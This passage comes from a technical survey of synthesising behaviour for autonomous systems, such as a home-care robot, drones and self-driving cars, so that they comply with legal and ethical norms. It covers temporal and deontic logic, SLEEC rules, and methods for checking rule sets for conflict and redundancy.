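# Synthesising the behaviour of autonomous systems to comply with legal and ethical norms

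## The task and the concepts it needs

Norm-compliant synthesis is the automatic computation of behaviour that lets an autonomous system, such as a care robot, a self-driving car or a software agent, pursue its goal while following legal, ethical or social norms. An engineer supplies a model of the system and its surroundings, a goal, and the norms in a formal language. An algorithm then returns behaviour that fits all three, or reports that it found none. The subject joins two fields that Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) describe as previously disparate in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*. Researchers in AI and law have long encoded legislation as formal rules, mostly without connecting them to a physical machine. Robot safety researchers can keep a machine clear of an obstacle, but they have worked with geometry rather than norms.

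### The task

In Waldner and colleagues' formulation, the robot and its surroundings are in a joint state $s_t$ at each time step $t$. The robot picks an action $u_t$, and a transition function gives the next state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t)$. The robot receives only an observation of the state, $o_t = h(s_t)$, such as a camera image. The goal is a set of states to reach, and the law is a set of formal rules. A plan is a finite sequence of actions $(u_0, \dots, u_{K-1})$. It is *goal-reaching* if the state after the last action lies in the goal set, and *law-compliant* if none of its actions violates any conclusion derived from the rules. A plan need not have either property, because a planner also has to reason about plans that lack both. The robot executes only the first action and then plans again.

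Engineers choose how to weigh the two properties against each other. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) distinguishes three versions of the problem. Engineers may look for any behaviour that satisfies the specification (the formal statement of what the behaviour must satisfy), or for the one that does so in the least time or with the least energy. Where no behaviour fully satisfies the specification, they may look for the one that comes closest. This last version is hard to avoid when the specification includes norms, because two duties can conflict in a situation that nobody foresaw.

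### Norms

A norm is a statement that something is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, whatever its source. The examples below concern ALMI, a prototype home-care robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook, and calls for help in an emergency. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) wrote several rules for it in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*. The obligation and the prohibition are theirs; the other two examples are invented to match.

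- **Obligation:** when the smoke detector sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes.
- **Prohibition:** when the user is on the floor but does not assent to a call, the robot must not call emergency support for the next four minutes.
- **Permission:** the robot may enter the bedroom, otherwise closed to it, if it hears a cry for help.
- **Constitutive norm:** a person lying on the floor counts as a person who has fallen, unless that person is doing floor exercises.

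Logicians write $O\,p$ for "$p$ is obligatory", $F\,p$ for "$p$ is forbidden" and $P\,p$ for "$p$ is permitted". In the usual treatment, which Alcaraz (2026) sets out in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, each can be defined in terms of the others. Forbidding $p$ is the same as obliging its opposite, $F\,p \leftrightarrow O\,\neg p$, and $p$ is permitted exactly when its opposite is not obligatory, $P\,p \leftrightarrow \neg O\,\neg p$. A permission is then only the absence of a prohibition. The bedroom rule goes further and overrides a prohibition that would otherwise hold. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) calls this a strong permission and treats it as an exception.

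Constitutive norms connect what a machine can observe to the terms used in laws, in the form "in context C, X counts as Y". They impose no obligations themselves. In Alcaraz's example, taking an item and leaving the store without paying counts as stealing it, unless the person is the store's manager. Neufeld uses a traffic rule to show why such definitions matter. Drivers may not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right at one if it is safe. A human driver sees at once that the permission is an exception to the ban, but a program needs a further norm, that turning right counts as proceeding, to connect the two rules. To apply the permission, it also needs a norm such as "moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe".

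A *normative requirement* is a norm that people have made concrete enough for a given system that they can check whether the system met it. "Respect the user's autonomy" is a norm but not a normative requirement, because no one could check a robot's log against it. Calinescu and colleagues write normative requirements as SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules, which have the form "when X happens, do Y, unless Z".

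### Traces and temporal logic

Most norms concern a sequence of events. For example, whether a robot called for help in time depends on when the person fell and what the robot did afterwards, which a single snapshot doesn't show. Judging compliance therefore requires the *trace*, the sequence of states and actions in one run of the system. Formal methods usually reduce each state to the set of atomic propositions (simple statements) that are true in it. In the survey by Tumova and colleagues, a robot that leaves its charging station and drives to the kitchen produces a sequence beginning {lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi}.

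Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for separating wanted sequences from unwanted ones. It combines atomic propositions with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and adds operators for time. Four of them do most of the work:

| Operator | True at a given step when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| next, $\mathcal{X}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at the following step | One step from now, the robot is listening |
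| eventually, $\mathcal{F}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step | The robot gets back to its charger |
| always, $\mathcal{G}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step | The robot stays off the wet floor |
| until, $\varphi\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi$ | $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that | The robot grips the cup until the user holds it |

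Only "next" and "until" are basic. "Eventually $\varphi$" abbreviates "true until $\varphi$", and "always $\varphi$" abbreviates "not eventually not $\varphi$". The operators can be nested, and rules for machines often use the pattern $\mathcal{G}(\mathit{fall} \Rightarrow \mathcal{F}\,\mathit{call})$, which means that whenever someone falls, a call eventually follows.

A robot that calls a week after the fall still satisfies that formula, because LTL counts steps and has no clock. Real duties have deadlines, and *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) attaches one to every obligation and prohibition. The ALMI rules give theirs in minutes. Engineers can express deadlines by fixing the length of a step and counting steps with "next", or by using a related logic whose operators carry time intervals. A deeper difficulty is that LTL describes what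 happens but has no operator for what ought to happen. Neufeld considers it ideal for straightforward safety constraints but less suited to legal or ethical norms, which have exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations (duties that arise when another duty is broken).

### Plans, controllers and policies

A plan fixes all its actions in advance, which is enough when every action has one known outcome. It doesn't work when the robot asks a fallen person "Are you all right?", because the right next action depends on the reply. The robot then needs a *controller*, a component that chooses each action based on what the system has observed so far. The simplest kind is a *policy*, a rule that determines which action to take in each state, possibly at random. An example is "If the user has answered, ask for assent; if not, call for help."

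Where engineers can put probabilities on the outcomes, the standard model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a function $P(s, a, s')$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s, a)$. In a toy MDP for the care robot, asking the question might lead to the state "user answers" with probability 0.8 and to "no answer" with probability 0.2. The usual aim is a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards,

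$$E\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. To connect norms to the model, Alcaraz uses a *labelled* MDP, which adds a function from each state to the atomic propositions true in it. Rules can then refer to the labels.

Obeying some rules requires memory. A robot whose policy depends only on the current state cannot obey "do not ask the same question twice" unless the state records whether the robot has already asked. Tumova and colleagues note that controllers synthesised for temporal-logic specifications in an MDP therefore depend, to a limited extent, on history. They are often small automata that track what has happened and return the next action.

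Such a model can represent norms as limits or as penalties. Waldner and colleagues built one planner that discards every action it predicts to be illegal, and another that adds a penalty $\lambda$ for each predicted violation. The second planner takes an illegal route whenever doing so gains more than $\lambda$ in progress towards the goal per predicted violation. That may be tolerable for a parking rule, but it is harder to accept for a ban on injuring people, where choosing between a limit and a penalty is itself an ethical decision.

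### Synthesis, verification and the design of norms

In verification, an engineer gives a checking tool a finished design and the rules, and the tool either confirms that every trace of the design obeys the rules or produces a counterexample. Calinescu and colleagues describe a candidate design for ALMI that let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The rule required a call within four minutes of a fall. The tool returned a trace in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and five ticks of a one-minute clock pass before the call. The engineers must then change the design and check it again.

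In synthesis, by contrast, the algorithm takes the rules and the model and computes the behaviour. If the method is sound, no separate search for counterexamples is needed, at least within the model. A failed verification rules out one design, though a better one may exist. If a complete synthesis method finds nothing, no controller of the kind it searches for can satisfy the specification in that model, so someone has to change the rules, the assumptions or the machine. Synthesis takes more computation than verification because the algorithm must search through possible behaviours, while a verifier examines only one.

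Both activities take the norms as given. Designing the norms is a separate synthesis problem, which researchers on multi-agent systems study as *social laws*. In *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, Galimullin and Kuijer (2024) take a model of several agents, a starting state and a goal, and seek a law that states when each agent may take each action, so that the goal holds once the law constrains the agents. They prove the problem NP-complete, which means roughly that a computer can check a proposed law quickly but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. They trace the field to a 1995 paper by Shoham and Tennenholtz, which proved the same complexity for simpler laws. For example, a warehouse operator who draws up right-of-way rules for a fleet of robots is designing a social law, while the maker of a single robot that has to work under those rules is synthesising behaviour.

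### What every guarantee depends on

Synthesis appeals to engineers because it comes with a proof that the controller satisfies a given formula in a formal model. That proof carries over to a real kitchen with a person on the floor only if three conditions hold.

*Rules may not express what their writers meant.* The ALMI rule about assent forbids the robot to call for help unless the user assents. An unconscious user cannot assent, so a controller that provably obeys the rule will not call for help when it matters most. Calinescu and colleagues repair the rule by limiting the ban to responsive users, so the robot needs a way to detect responsiveness. Even a rule that looks exact can be ambiguous. Waldner and colleagues had a simulated robot arm push a cube across a grid of nine cells with the centre cell off limits. The restriction could apply to the cube's midpoint or to its whole footprint,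 and to its position at each time step or along its entire path. All these readings are faithful to the rule, but they yielded drastically different rates of compliance.

Tumova and colleagues say that many synthesis methods assume perfect models of the robot and its environment, and that this assumption fails in practice. In their example of an underwater vehicle, underestimating the currents risks losing the vehicle, but overestimating them to be safe may leave no plan that satisfies the specification. Engineers can instead compute the strongest disturbance under which the vehicle can still meet its specification, and let people decide whether the sea is calm enough that day.

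*The sensors report the facts correctly.* Legal rules apply to facts, but a robot has only its sensor readings. In the cube experiment, the planner discarded every action that it predicted would break the law, yet only 64.7 per cent of its 400 runs were lawful. Adding a margin for perceptual uncertainty raised this to 88.7 per cent. Sensing errors and errors in the learned model that predicted the cube's motion both gave the legal reasoner false facts. Even without the margin, the planner complied with the law 5.9 times as often as one with no legal layer.

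False readings also make it unclear what "compliant" should mean. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) distinguishes the decision that minimises violations relative to the agent's beliefs from the one that minimises them relative to the facts. It gives conditions, including truthful beliefs, under which the two coincide. A robot whose fall detector misses a fall can be blameless relative to its beliefs but still breach its duty relative to the facts, and only the facts matter to the person who has fallen.

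### The stages of the work

People first write the norms as precise rules and check them for conflicts. They choose a logic that can handle exceptions and broken duties, and an algorithm then synthesises the behaviour. While the system runs, other components may enforce the rules, such as a shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Engineers then have to update the rules and behaviour as norms and surroundings change, and someone has to judge whether the finished system complies. Calinescu and colleagues divide development into five stages and let engineers return from any stage to an earlier one. If a stage still cannot succeed, they say the system should not be deployed, and they count cancelling it as a good result.

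## Writing the norms as precise rules and checking them for conflicts

Few norms are written precisely enough for an engineer to check a machine against them. Care guidelines call for "dignity" and traffic treaties for a "sufficient" distance, and a lawyer and a roboticist may interpret these words differently. Researchers have turned such texts into formal rules in two main ways. For care robots and drones, a group centred on the University of York starts from broad principles and refines them into rules with the people whom the machine will affect. For self-driving cars, researchers translate the statute clause by clause.

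### From principle to rule

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the York procedure in five stages. Its example is a robot that helps a person get dressed at home. The robot has cameras, voice recognition and a link to a remote support team, and it can open and close the curtains. Its user wears a smart watch that detects falls.

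The participants, who include users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers, first list the principles relevant to the robot and the home it will work in. Townsend and colleagues start with the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven duties (fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence, benevolence, self-improvement and justice) and add principles from law, professional codes and local custom. They don't rank the principles in advance because they hold that a principle's weight depends on the setting. For the dressing robot, the list includes autonomy, privacy, and the duties to benefit the user and avoid harm.

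Engineers cannot program a principle such as autonomy directly, so in the second stage the participants look for a *proxy*, something actionable that stands in for the principle. The user's assent, for example, is a proxy for autonomy. The participants then connect each proxy to a capability of the robot, such as voice recognition, which lets the user give assent. A rule about the user's emotions is useless if the robot cannot detect them, and sometimes engineers must add a capability to support a rule that everyone wants. The exercise also exposes side effects, such as the greater privacy concerns raised by a camera-based motion sensor than by an infrared one, although both detect motion.

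The mapping produces simple preliminary rules, such as "when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot should open them". In the third stage, the participants ask what could go wrong. In this example, the user may be undressed, so opening the curtains could violate their privacy. In the fourth stage, the participants treat this as a conflict between autonomy and privacy and resolve it by adding a defeater, a condition under which the rule does not apply or gives way to another response. The robot now refuses to open the curtains if the user is undressed, and explains why.

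In the fifth stage, they examine the amended rule as if it were new. A user may become highly distressed if the robot refuses to open the curtains, so they add a second defeater, under which the robot opens them despite the loss of privacy. If the robot detects distress by emotion recognition, it may be legally required to tell the user that it does so, which calls for another rule.

The participants could keep refining a rule indefinitely. Townsend and colleagues argue that a rule with every possible exception built in would be too long for anyone to learn or use, and they advise stopping when further refinement no longer adds confidence. Deciding when to stop is therefore a judgement, and Calinescu and colleagues, in their 2026 account of the whole process, list formal stopping criteria among the things researchers still have to develop. The procedure also doesn't guarantee agreement. Its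 originators call it a proof of concept and accept that some moral conflicts will survive any amount of discussion. A different panel could rank privacy above distress and end up with a robot that behaves differently. Another of their sample rules requires the robot to close the curtains before dressing the user, unless the home is on the third floor or above, but this exception makes sense only if nobody lives opposite.

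### The SLEEC rule language

Once the participants agree on a rule in English, they write it in a small formal language. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, developed its syntax together with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. A specification first declares the *events* that can happen, with capitalised names, and the *measures* that the system can read at any time, with lower-case names. The rules then use five constructions:

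| Construction | Meaning |
|---|---|
| when E and p then R | If event E happens while condition p holds, response R must follow |
| R within t | The response has a deadline |
| R within t otherwise S | If the deadline passes without R, S must follow |
| not R within t | R must not happen for a period t |
| unless q then S | If q holds, S replaces the response; with no S, the duty lapses |

Applied to ALMI, the home-care robot of the previous section, the language gives three rules, which Calinescu and colleagues use throughout their paper:

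| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | userOccupied, then RemindLater |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | (none) |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | not humanAssents, then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes |

A rule can have several exceptions, and the last one that applies takes precedence. In one of Getir Yaman and colleagues' rules for a firefighting drone, the drone must sound an alarm when it switches on its camera. If a person is nearby, it must fly home instead, because a loud alarm close to someone is antisocial. If the air is hotter than 35 °C, the rule imposes no duty, because a likely fire outweighs the bystander's privacy. A drone that detects both a person and the heat follows the last exception and keeps filming. The language takes this treatment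 of exceptions from defeasible logic, which the next section explains.

Two details of the language will matter for ALMI. A prohibition must have a time limit, because an unlimited one would permanently disable the capability. The system reads the measures in an exception when the rule is triggered, so later changes to them do not affect the choice between the main response and the exception.

Getir Yaman and colleagues asked five experts, from psychology, ethics, law and engineering, to write rules for the drone and for a dressing robot. The experts found the language intuitive, but they had to change some of their rules to fit it. They could not require two events in one response, and they had to replace phrases like "in a few minutes" with a number. In the formal version of the curtain rule, the robot opens the curtains within 60 seconds, or refuses within 30 if the user is underdressed,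 but opens them anyway if the user's distress is above "medium". This last condition replaces the experts' phrase "highly distressed" with a point on a scale, and the robot must estimate the user's distress from signs such as heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice.

### Traffic law as temporal logic

The numbers are harder to settle when the norm is a statute, because a court may later disagree with them. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) takes motorway driving rules from the German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions, and translates them into metric temporal logic, which adds time intervals to LTL. It checks the formulas against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles.

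Take the rule on following distance. Section 4 of the German regulations requires drivers, as a rule, to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to be able to stop even if it brakes suddenly. To make this checkable, an engineer compares two stopping distances. Let the following car drive at speed $v_e$, react after a delay $\delta$ and brake with deceleration $b_e$, while the leading car drives at $v_l$ and brakes with $b_l$. If the follower is at least as fast as the leader and brakes no harder, it avoids a collision exactly when the gap is larger than

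$$d_{\text{safe}} = v_e\,\delta + \frac{v_e^2}{2 b_e} - \frac{v_l^2}{2 b_l}.$$

The first term is the distance the follower covers before it reacts, and the other two are the braking distances. Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the follower reacts in half a second. If both can brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap is 15 metres. If the follower manages only 6 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet under its tyres, the gap rises to about 34 metres. German drivers learn a rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h, which gives 54 metres. All three figures are precise and plausible readings of the statute, which fixes neither a reaction time nor a braking force, so whoever writes the formula has to choose them.

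In simplified form, the rule then becomes

$$\mathcal{G}\,\big(\mathit{sameLane} \wedge \mathit{inFront} \wedge \neg\,\mathit{recentCutIn} \Rightarrow \mathit{safeDistance}\big).$$

The car must always keep the safe distance from a vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle has just cut in. The exception exists because a driver who is cut off loses the safe distance through no fault of their own and needs a few seconds to restore it. The statute also doesn't specify how long the exception lasts.

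Henry Prakken, a researcher in AI and law, doubts that precise rules can capture traffic law as a whole. In *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law* (2017), he examined Dutch traffic law and found the features that have long made legislation hard to model on computers: exceptions, conflicts between rules, vague and open-ended terms, and the need for common sense. For example, Dutch law forbids any behaviour on the road that causes or could cause danger, or that obstructs other traffic. Engineers can write formulas for specific requirements such as following distance, but no list of formulas covers everything that could be dangerous.

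Engineers can answer part of this by choosing cautious numbers. A car that always keeps 54 metres satisfies each of the three readings above, so its designers need not know which one a court would adopt. This works only where a larger margin creates no other problem. On a crowded motorway, a very long gap invites other cars to cut in, and a car that keeps falling back to restore it may obstruct traffic. Engineers can also replace the sharp threshold with a fuzzy representation, which assigns each gap a degree of safety between 0 and 1. A gap of 33 metres then counts as almost safe, whereas the strict formula, with its limit of 34, reports a violation. This matches how people use the word "safe", but someone must still decide how the degree of safety varies with the gap and at which degree the car has to act. Neither approach helps much with the general ban on dangerous behaviour, and Prakken's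 objection still applies there.

### Translation by language models

Translating a traffic code by hand takes someone who knows both the law and the logic, so researchers have tried having language models write the first draft. Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) built *TR2MTL*, which prompts a model with worked examples to translate English traffic rules step by step into metric temporal logic. They intend a person to review the result.

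Software can easily test whether a formula is grammatical, but a person has the harder job of checking that it means what was intended. It would be easy to get this wrong with the ALMI rules. "Do not call for help if the user refuses" and "do not call for help unless the user agrees" sound alike, and both translate into well-formed rules. But when the user says nothing, which is the case that matters most, the first rule allows the robot to call and the second forbids it. A reviewer who only compares the English sentence with the formula won't notice a mistake that was already in the English. To catch it, someone has to work out what the rule would make the robot do.

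### Four kinds of fault

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines four faults that a program can check for in a set of rules $R$. The notation $\mathcal{L}(R)$ means the set of all traces that obey every rule in $R$.

| Fault | Definition | Example from a care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Some situation triggers a rule, and no continuation obeys all the rules | On request, open the curtains within 30 minutes; on the same request, keep them closed for 40 |
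| Redundancy | Removing rule $r$ allows no new behaviour: $\mathcal{L}(R \setminus r) \subseteq \mathcal{L}(R)$ | A 30-minute deadline that other rules already guarantee |
| Over-restrictiveness | No permitted trace contains a desired behaviour $p$: $\mathcal{L}(R) \cap \mathcal{L}(p) = \emptyset$ | The robot cannot stay with a fallen user |
| Insufficiency | Some permitted trace contains an unwanted behaviour $c$: $\mathcal{L}(R) \cap \mathcal{L}(c) \neq \emptyset$ | The robot may expose an undressed user |

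The conflict in the table arises every time someone asks for the curtains to open. Other conflicts depend on timing. Suppose a call to the support team obliges the robot to open the curtains within 40 minutes, and another rule bars it from opening them for 30 minutes after a request. If the request comes 5 minutes after the call, the ban ends 5 minutes before the deadline. If it comes 10 minutes after the call and the curtains are still closed, the ban lasts until the deadline, leaving the robot no time to open them. A reviewer comparing the two rules could easily miss this conflict because they are compatible most of the time.

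Rules that look harmless one by one can be over-restrictive together. In Feng and colleagues' example, the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and must leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, although the designers wanted it to stay for at least 30.

Insufficiency often comes from an exception that does less than its writer thought. The rule "Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is underdressed" only releases the robot from its duty to open the curtains when the user is underdressed. It doesn't forbid opening them, so a robot that opens them anyway still complies. To protect the user's privacy, the panel has to add a prohibition, as the dressing-robot rule does by requiring the robot to refuse.

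A program can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone. To check whether the rules block something the system must be able to do, or allow something it must never do, the program needs people to list those things. If nobody lists staying with a fallen user as something the robot must be able to do, the program won't detect that the rules prevent it.

### Checking rules in pairs

Getir Yaman and colleagues check the rules two at a time. They translate each one into tock-CSP, a notation that describes a process by the events it can take part in, with a special event, *tock*, for the passing of one unit of time. A rule becomes a process that waits for its trigger and then allows only behaviour that fits the required response. To compare two rules, the tool runs their processes in parallel, so that an event they share can happen only when both allow it. Another process holds the measures,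 so that both rules use the same values. The model checker FDR then explores every state the pair can reach. If it finds a state where nothing more can happen, or where only time can pass, the rules conflict, and FDR returns the trace that led there.

FDR's search found a conflict between two of the drone's rules. When the battery is critical and the temperature is below 25 °C, the drone must fly home within one minute. For five minutes after sounding its alarm, it must not fly home, so that it keeps away from the operators while the alarm is loud. In the trace FDR found, the battery becomes critical when the temperature is 20 °C, the alarm sounds 13 seconds later, and another 47 seconds pass. At that point the first rule requires the drone to fly home, but the second forbids it.

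For redundancy, FDR tests whether every trace that one rule allows is also allowed by the other. If so, the second rule adds nothing. The experts' rules, together with several that the researchers wrote themselves, gave these results:

| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the start | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicting pairs | 8 | 3 |
| Redundant pairs | 22 | 6 |
| Rules after repair | 9 | 16 |

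The experts confirmed that every reported fault was genuine, but few were deep moral disagreements. Most of the redundancies arose because the drone has few capabilities, so several experts had written much the same rule for it. The conflicts in the dressing-robot rules arose because experts had written the same rule using different names for the same capability. They resolved each conflict by deleting a rule. Checks like these are therefore also useful for testing whether a panel shares a vocabulary.

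Checking the rules in pairs is practical because rules with no event in common cannot conflict. The 21 rules for the dressing robot form 210 pairs, of which only 49 needed checking. With the original deadlines, the checks for conflict and redundancy together took no more than 2,300 seconds (about 38 minutes) on a large server. Longer deadlines slow the checks because the measures can change with every tick of the clock, so each extra tick multiplies the states that FDR has to explore. When Getir Yaman and colleagues made all the deadlines eight times longer, the redundancy check on the full set did not finish within six hours.

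### Checking the whole set

Some faults involve more than two rules, so checking rules in pairs will miss them. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the first rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is underdressed. The second requires it to signal at once that it is about to open them, with the same exception, and the third requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. The second and third rules together guarantee what the first requires, so the first is redundant, but neither makes it redundant alone. If the panel extends the third rule's deadline to 40 minutes, the first rule is no longer redundant.

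Feng and colleagues therefore translate the entire set into first-order logic, with each event represented as an object that has a time and can carry measured values. Every fault except the timing-dependent kind of conflict, which they encode separately, then becomes a question of whether any trace fits a list of conditions:

- To find out whether a rule always conflicts, the tool keeps all the rules and adds the condition that this one is triggered. If no trace fits, triggering it always breaks something.
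- To test a rule for redundancy, it removes the rule and adds the condition that a trace violates it. If no trace fits, the remaining rules already enforce it.
- To test for over-restrictiveness, it adds a desired behaviour. If no trace fits, the rules exclude it.
- To test for insufficiency, it adds an unwanted behaviour. If a trace does fit, the rules fail to prevent it.

An automatic solver answers each question. When no trace fits, the solver produces a proof, which the tool uses to find and highlight the rules that caused the problem. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes the editor built around this method, in which people write rules, choose which faults to look for and read the diagnosis in the language of the rules. The diagnosis addresses a complaint from Getir Yaman and colleagues' experts, who wanted the pairwise tool to explain what caused a conflict. But the same experts liked working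 on two rules at a time and found the prospect of debugging a large set all at once overwhelming.

Feng and colleagues tried the method in nine case studies, which ranged from care robots to drones that look for tree disease and robots that work alongside people in factories. Eight people with technical and non-technical backgrounds wrote 233 rules, and the tool identified 62 faults in them, about one for every four rules, which is a high rate for rules written by specialists. The count includes only the four kinds of fault, so it doesn't measure how many rules were well-formed but unwise.

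The two methods complement each other, as Calinescu and colleagues point out, but they can give the same text different meanings. Suppose one rule requires an alarm, with no deadline, and another requires it within two seconds. Getir Yaman and colleagues treat the first rule as weaker because the alarm may come at any later time. Feng and colleagues define a response without a deadline as due immediately, which makes the first rule stricter. The methods also differ when one rule requires the drone to return home and another requires it to sound the alarm. In tock-CSP each rule blocks the other's response, so the two conflict, whereas in the logical version a drone that does both obeys both. A team that uses both tools on one set of rules should first settle how to interpret them, and the algorithm that later computes the behaviour has to use the same interpretation.

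### Repairing the ALMI rules

Both methods find something wrong with the three ALMI rules. The pairwise method reveals that R2 and R3 conflict when a fire follows a fall:

| Minute | What happens | R2 (smoke alarm) | R3 (person on the floor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user falls and does not assent to a call | No duty yet | Calling forbidden until minute 4 |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call required by minute 3 | Calling still forbidden |
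| 3 | The deadline passes | Broken if the robot has not called | Calling still forbidden |
| 4 | The ban ends | Too late | No further restriction |

A robot that calls at minute 2 breaks R3, and one that waits until the ban ends breaks R2. R2 and R3 conflict whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall, because the ban then covers the whole period for the required call.

Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute. Even if the alarm sounds at the moment of the fall, the robot still has a full minute to call lawfully after the ban ends. Adding an exception for fire wouldn't work in this language, because the robot checks the conditions of R3 when the person falls, at minute 0, and there is no smoke to detect at that moment. But with the shorter ban, when a conscious user refuses help, R3 prevents a call for only one minute. The panel has to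 decide whether this is acceptable, because no checker can.

The whole-set method exposes the flaw described in the previous section, that R3 forbids a call when the user is unconscious. This is a case of over-restrictiveness. R3 does not contradict any other rule here, and it becomes a fault only when someone states that the robot must be able to summon help for an unresponsive person. With both repairs the rule reads:

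| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3′ | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | not humanAssents and userResponsive, then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute |

The diagnosis also depends on the common-sense fact that someone who does not respond cannot assent. A solver treats *humanAssents* and *userResponsive* as unrelated names, so it allows a user to be unresponsive and still assent unless someone rules that out. Language models can also help supply these relations between capabilities, which people tend to take for granted. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, also from 2024, Feng and several of the same colleagues had a model propose them and passed them to the formal checker. People need to review these proposals as well, because the checker can miss a real fault if a relation is missing or report a nonexistent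 one if a relation is false.

Even the repaired rules can become impossible to keep, depending on what happens in the environment. If ALMI's fall detector reports the same person on the floor once a minute, every report triggers R3′ again under Feng and colleagues' definitions. As long as the user is responsive and does not assent, each report starts another one-minute ban just as the last ends. If the smoke alarm then sounds, the robot can never call in time. The conflict check misses this because it only tests whether the rules can still be kept in some possible future, such as one in which the detector stops reporting. A controller cannot stop the detector's reports, so it needs rules that it can keep whatever the environment does. This stronger property is called realisability, and synthesis algorithms test for it directly.

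## Choosing a logic that handles exceptions and broken duties

ALMI must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If its phone link is down, it will break that rule, but the rule still applies, and the robot still has to do something about the fire. Translating "$p$ is obligatory" as "always $p$", $\mathcal{G}\,p$, does not capture these remaining duties. A single step without $p$ makes the formula false for the whole trace, whether the robot then sounds a siren or goes back to cooking. And if the environment can prevent $p$, a synthesis algorithm finds no controller for $\mathcal{G}\,p$, so the robot is left without any behaviour.

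### The dispute over temporal logic

Guido Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that the difficulty goes deeper than one clumsy formula. People can break a norm without creating a contradiction, and the law often accepts a repaired violation as legal, though less than ideal. He tests LTL on a fictional privacy act modelled on Australian law:

1. Collecting personal information ($A$) is forbidden without a court order ($C$).
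2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it ($B$) excuses the collection.
3. Collecting medical information ($D$) is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company with no court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. The destruction excuses the offence of collecting personal information, but the company never had permission to collect it, so its collection of medical information remains illegal. About a dozen legal professionals, including judges, agreed without hesitation.

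To translate the act, Governatori writes a lasting prohibition of $A$ as $\mathcal{G}\,\neg A$. Permission, as the absence of a prohibition, then becomes $\neg\mathcal{G}\,\neg A$, which is the same as $\mathcal{F}\,A$, "$A$ eventually happens". With a court order, the prohibition and the permission would contradict each other, so he limits the prohibition to cases without one. The clause about destruction causes another problem. "If $A$ is forbidden and $A$ happens, then $B$" has the condition $\mathcal{G}\,\neg A \wedge A$, which can never be true. He therefore adds an operator $\otimes$. The formula $\varphi \otimes \psi$ holds if $\varphi$ always holds, or if $\varphi$ fails at some step and $\psi$ holds then or later. The act becomes:

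| Formula | Intended meaning | In the company's run |
|---|---|---|
| $\neg C \to (\neg A \otimes B)$ | Without an order, do not collect, or else destroy | True: the company collects, then destroys |
| $C \to \mathcal{F}\,A$ | An order permits collection | True: there is no order |
| $\mathcal{G}\,\neg A \to \mathcal{G}\,\neg D$ | If $A$ is forbidden, so is $D$ | True: $A$ happens, so the condition is false |
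| $\mathcal{F}\,A \to \mathcal{F}\,D$ | If $A$ is permitted, so is $D$ | True: both happen |

All four formulas are true, so the translation classifies an illegal run as compliant.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault. "You may collect" doesn't mean "you will eventually collect", and nobody should expect a formula that confuses them to work. They describe the runs directly instead:

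- **Fully compliant:** $\mathcal{G}\,(C \vee (\neg A \wedge \neg D))$
- **Weakly compliant:** $\mathcal{F}(\neg C \wedge A) \wedge \mathcal{G}(\neg C \wedge A \to \mathcal{F}B) \wedge \mathcal{G}(\neg C \to \neg D)$
- **Violating:** $\mathcal{F}\,(\neg C \wedge (D \vee (A \wedge \neg\mathcal{F}B)))$

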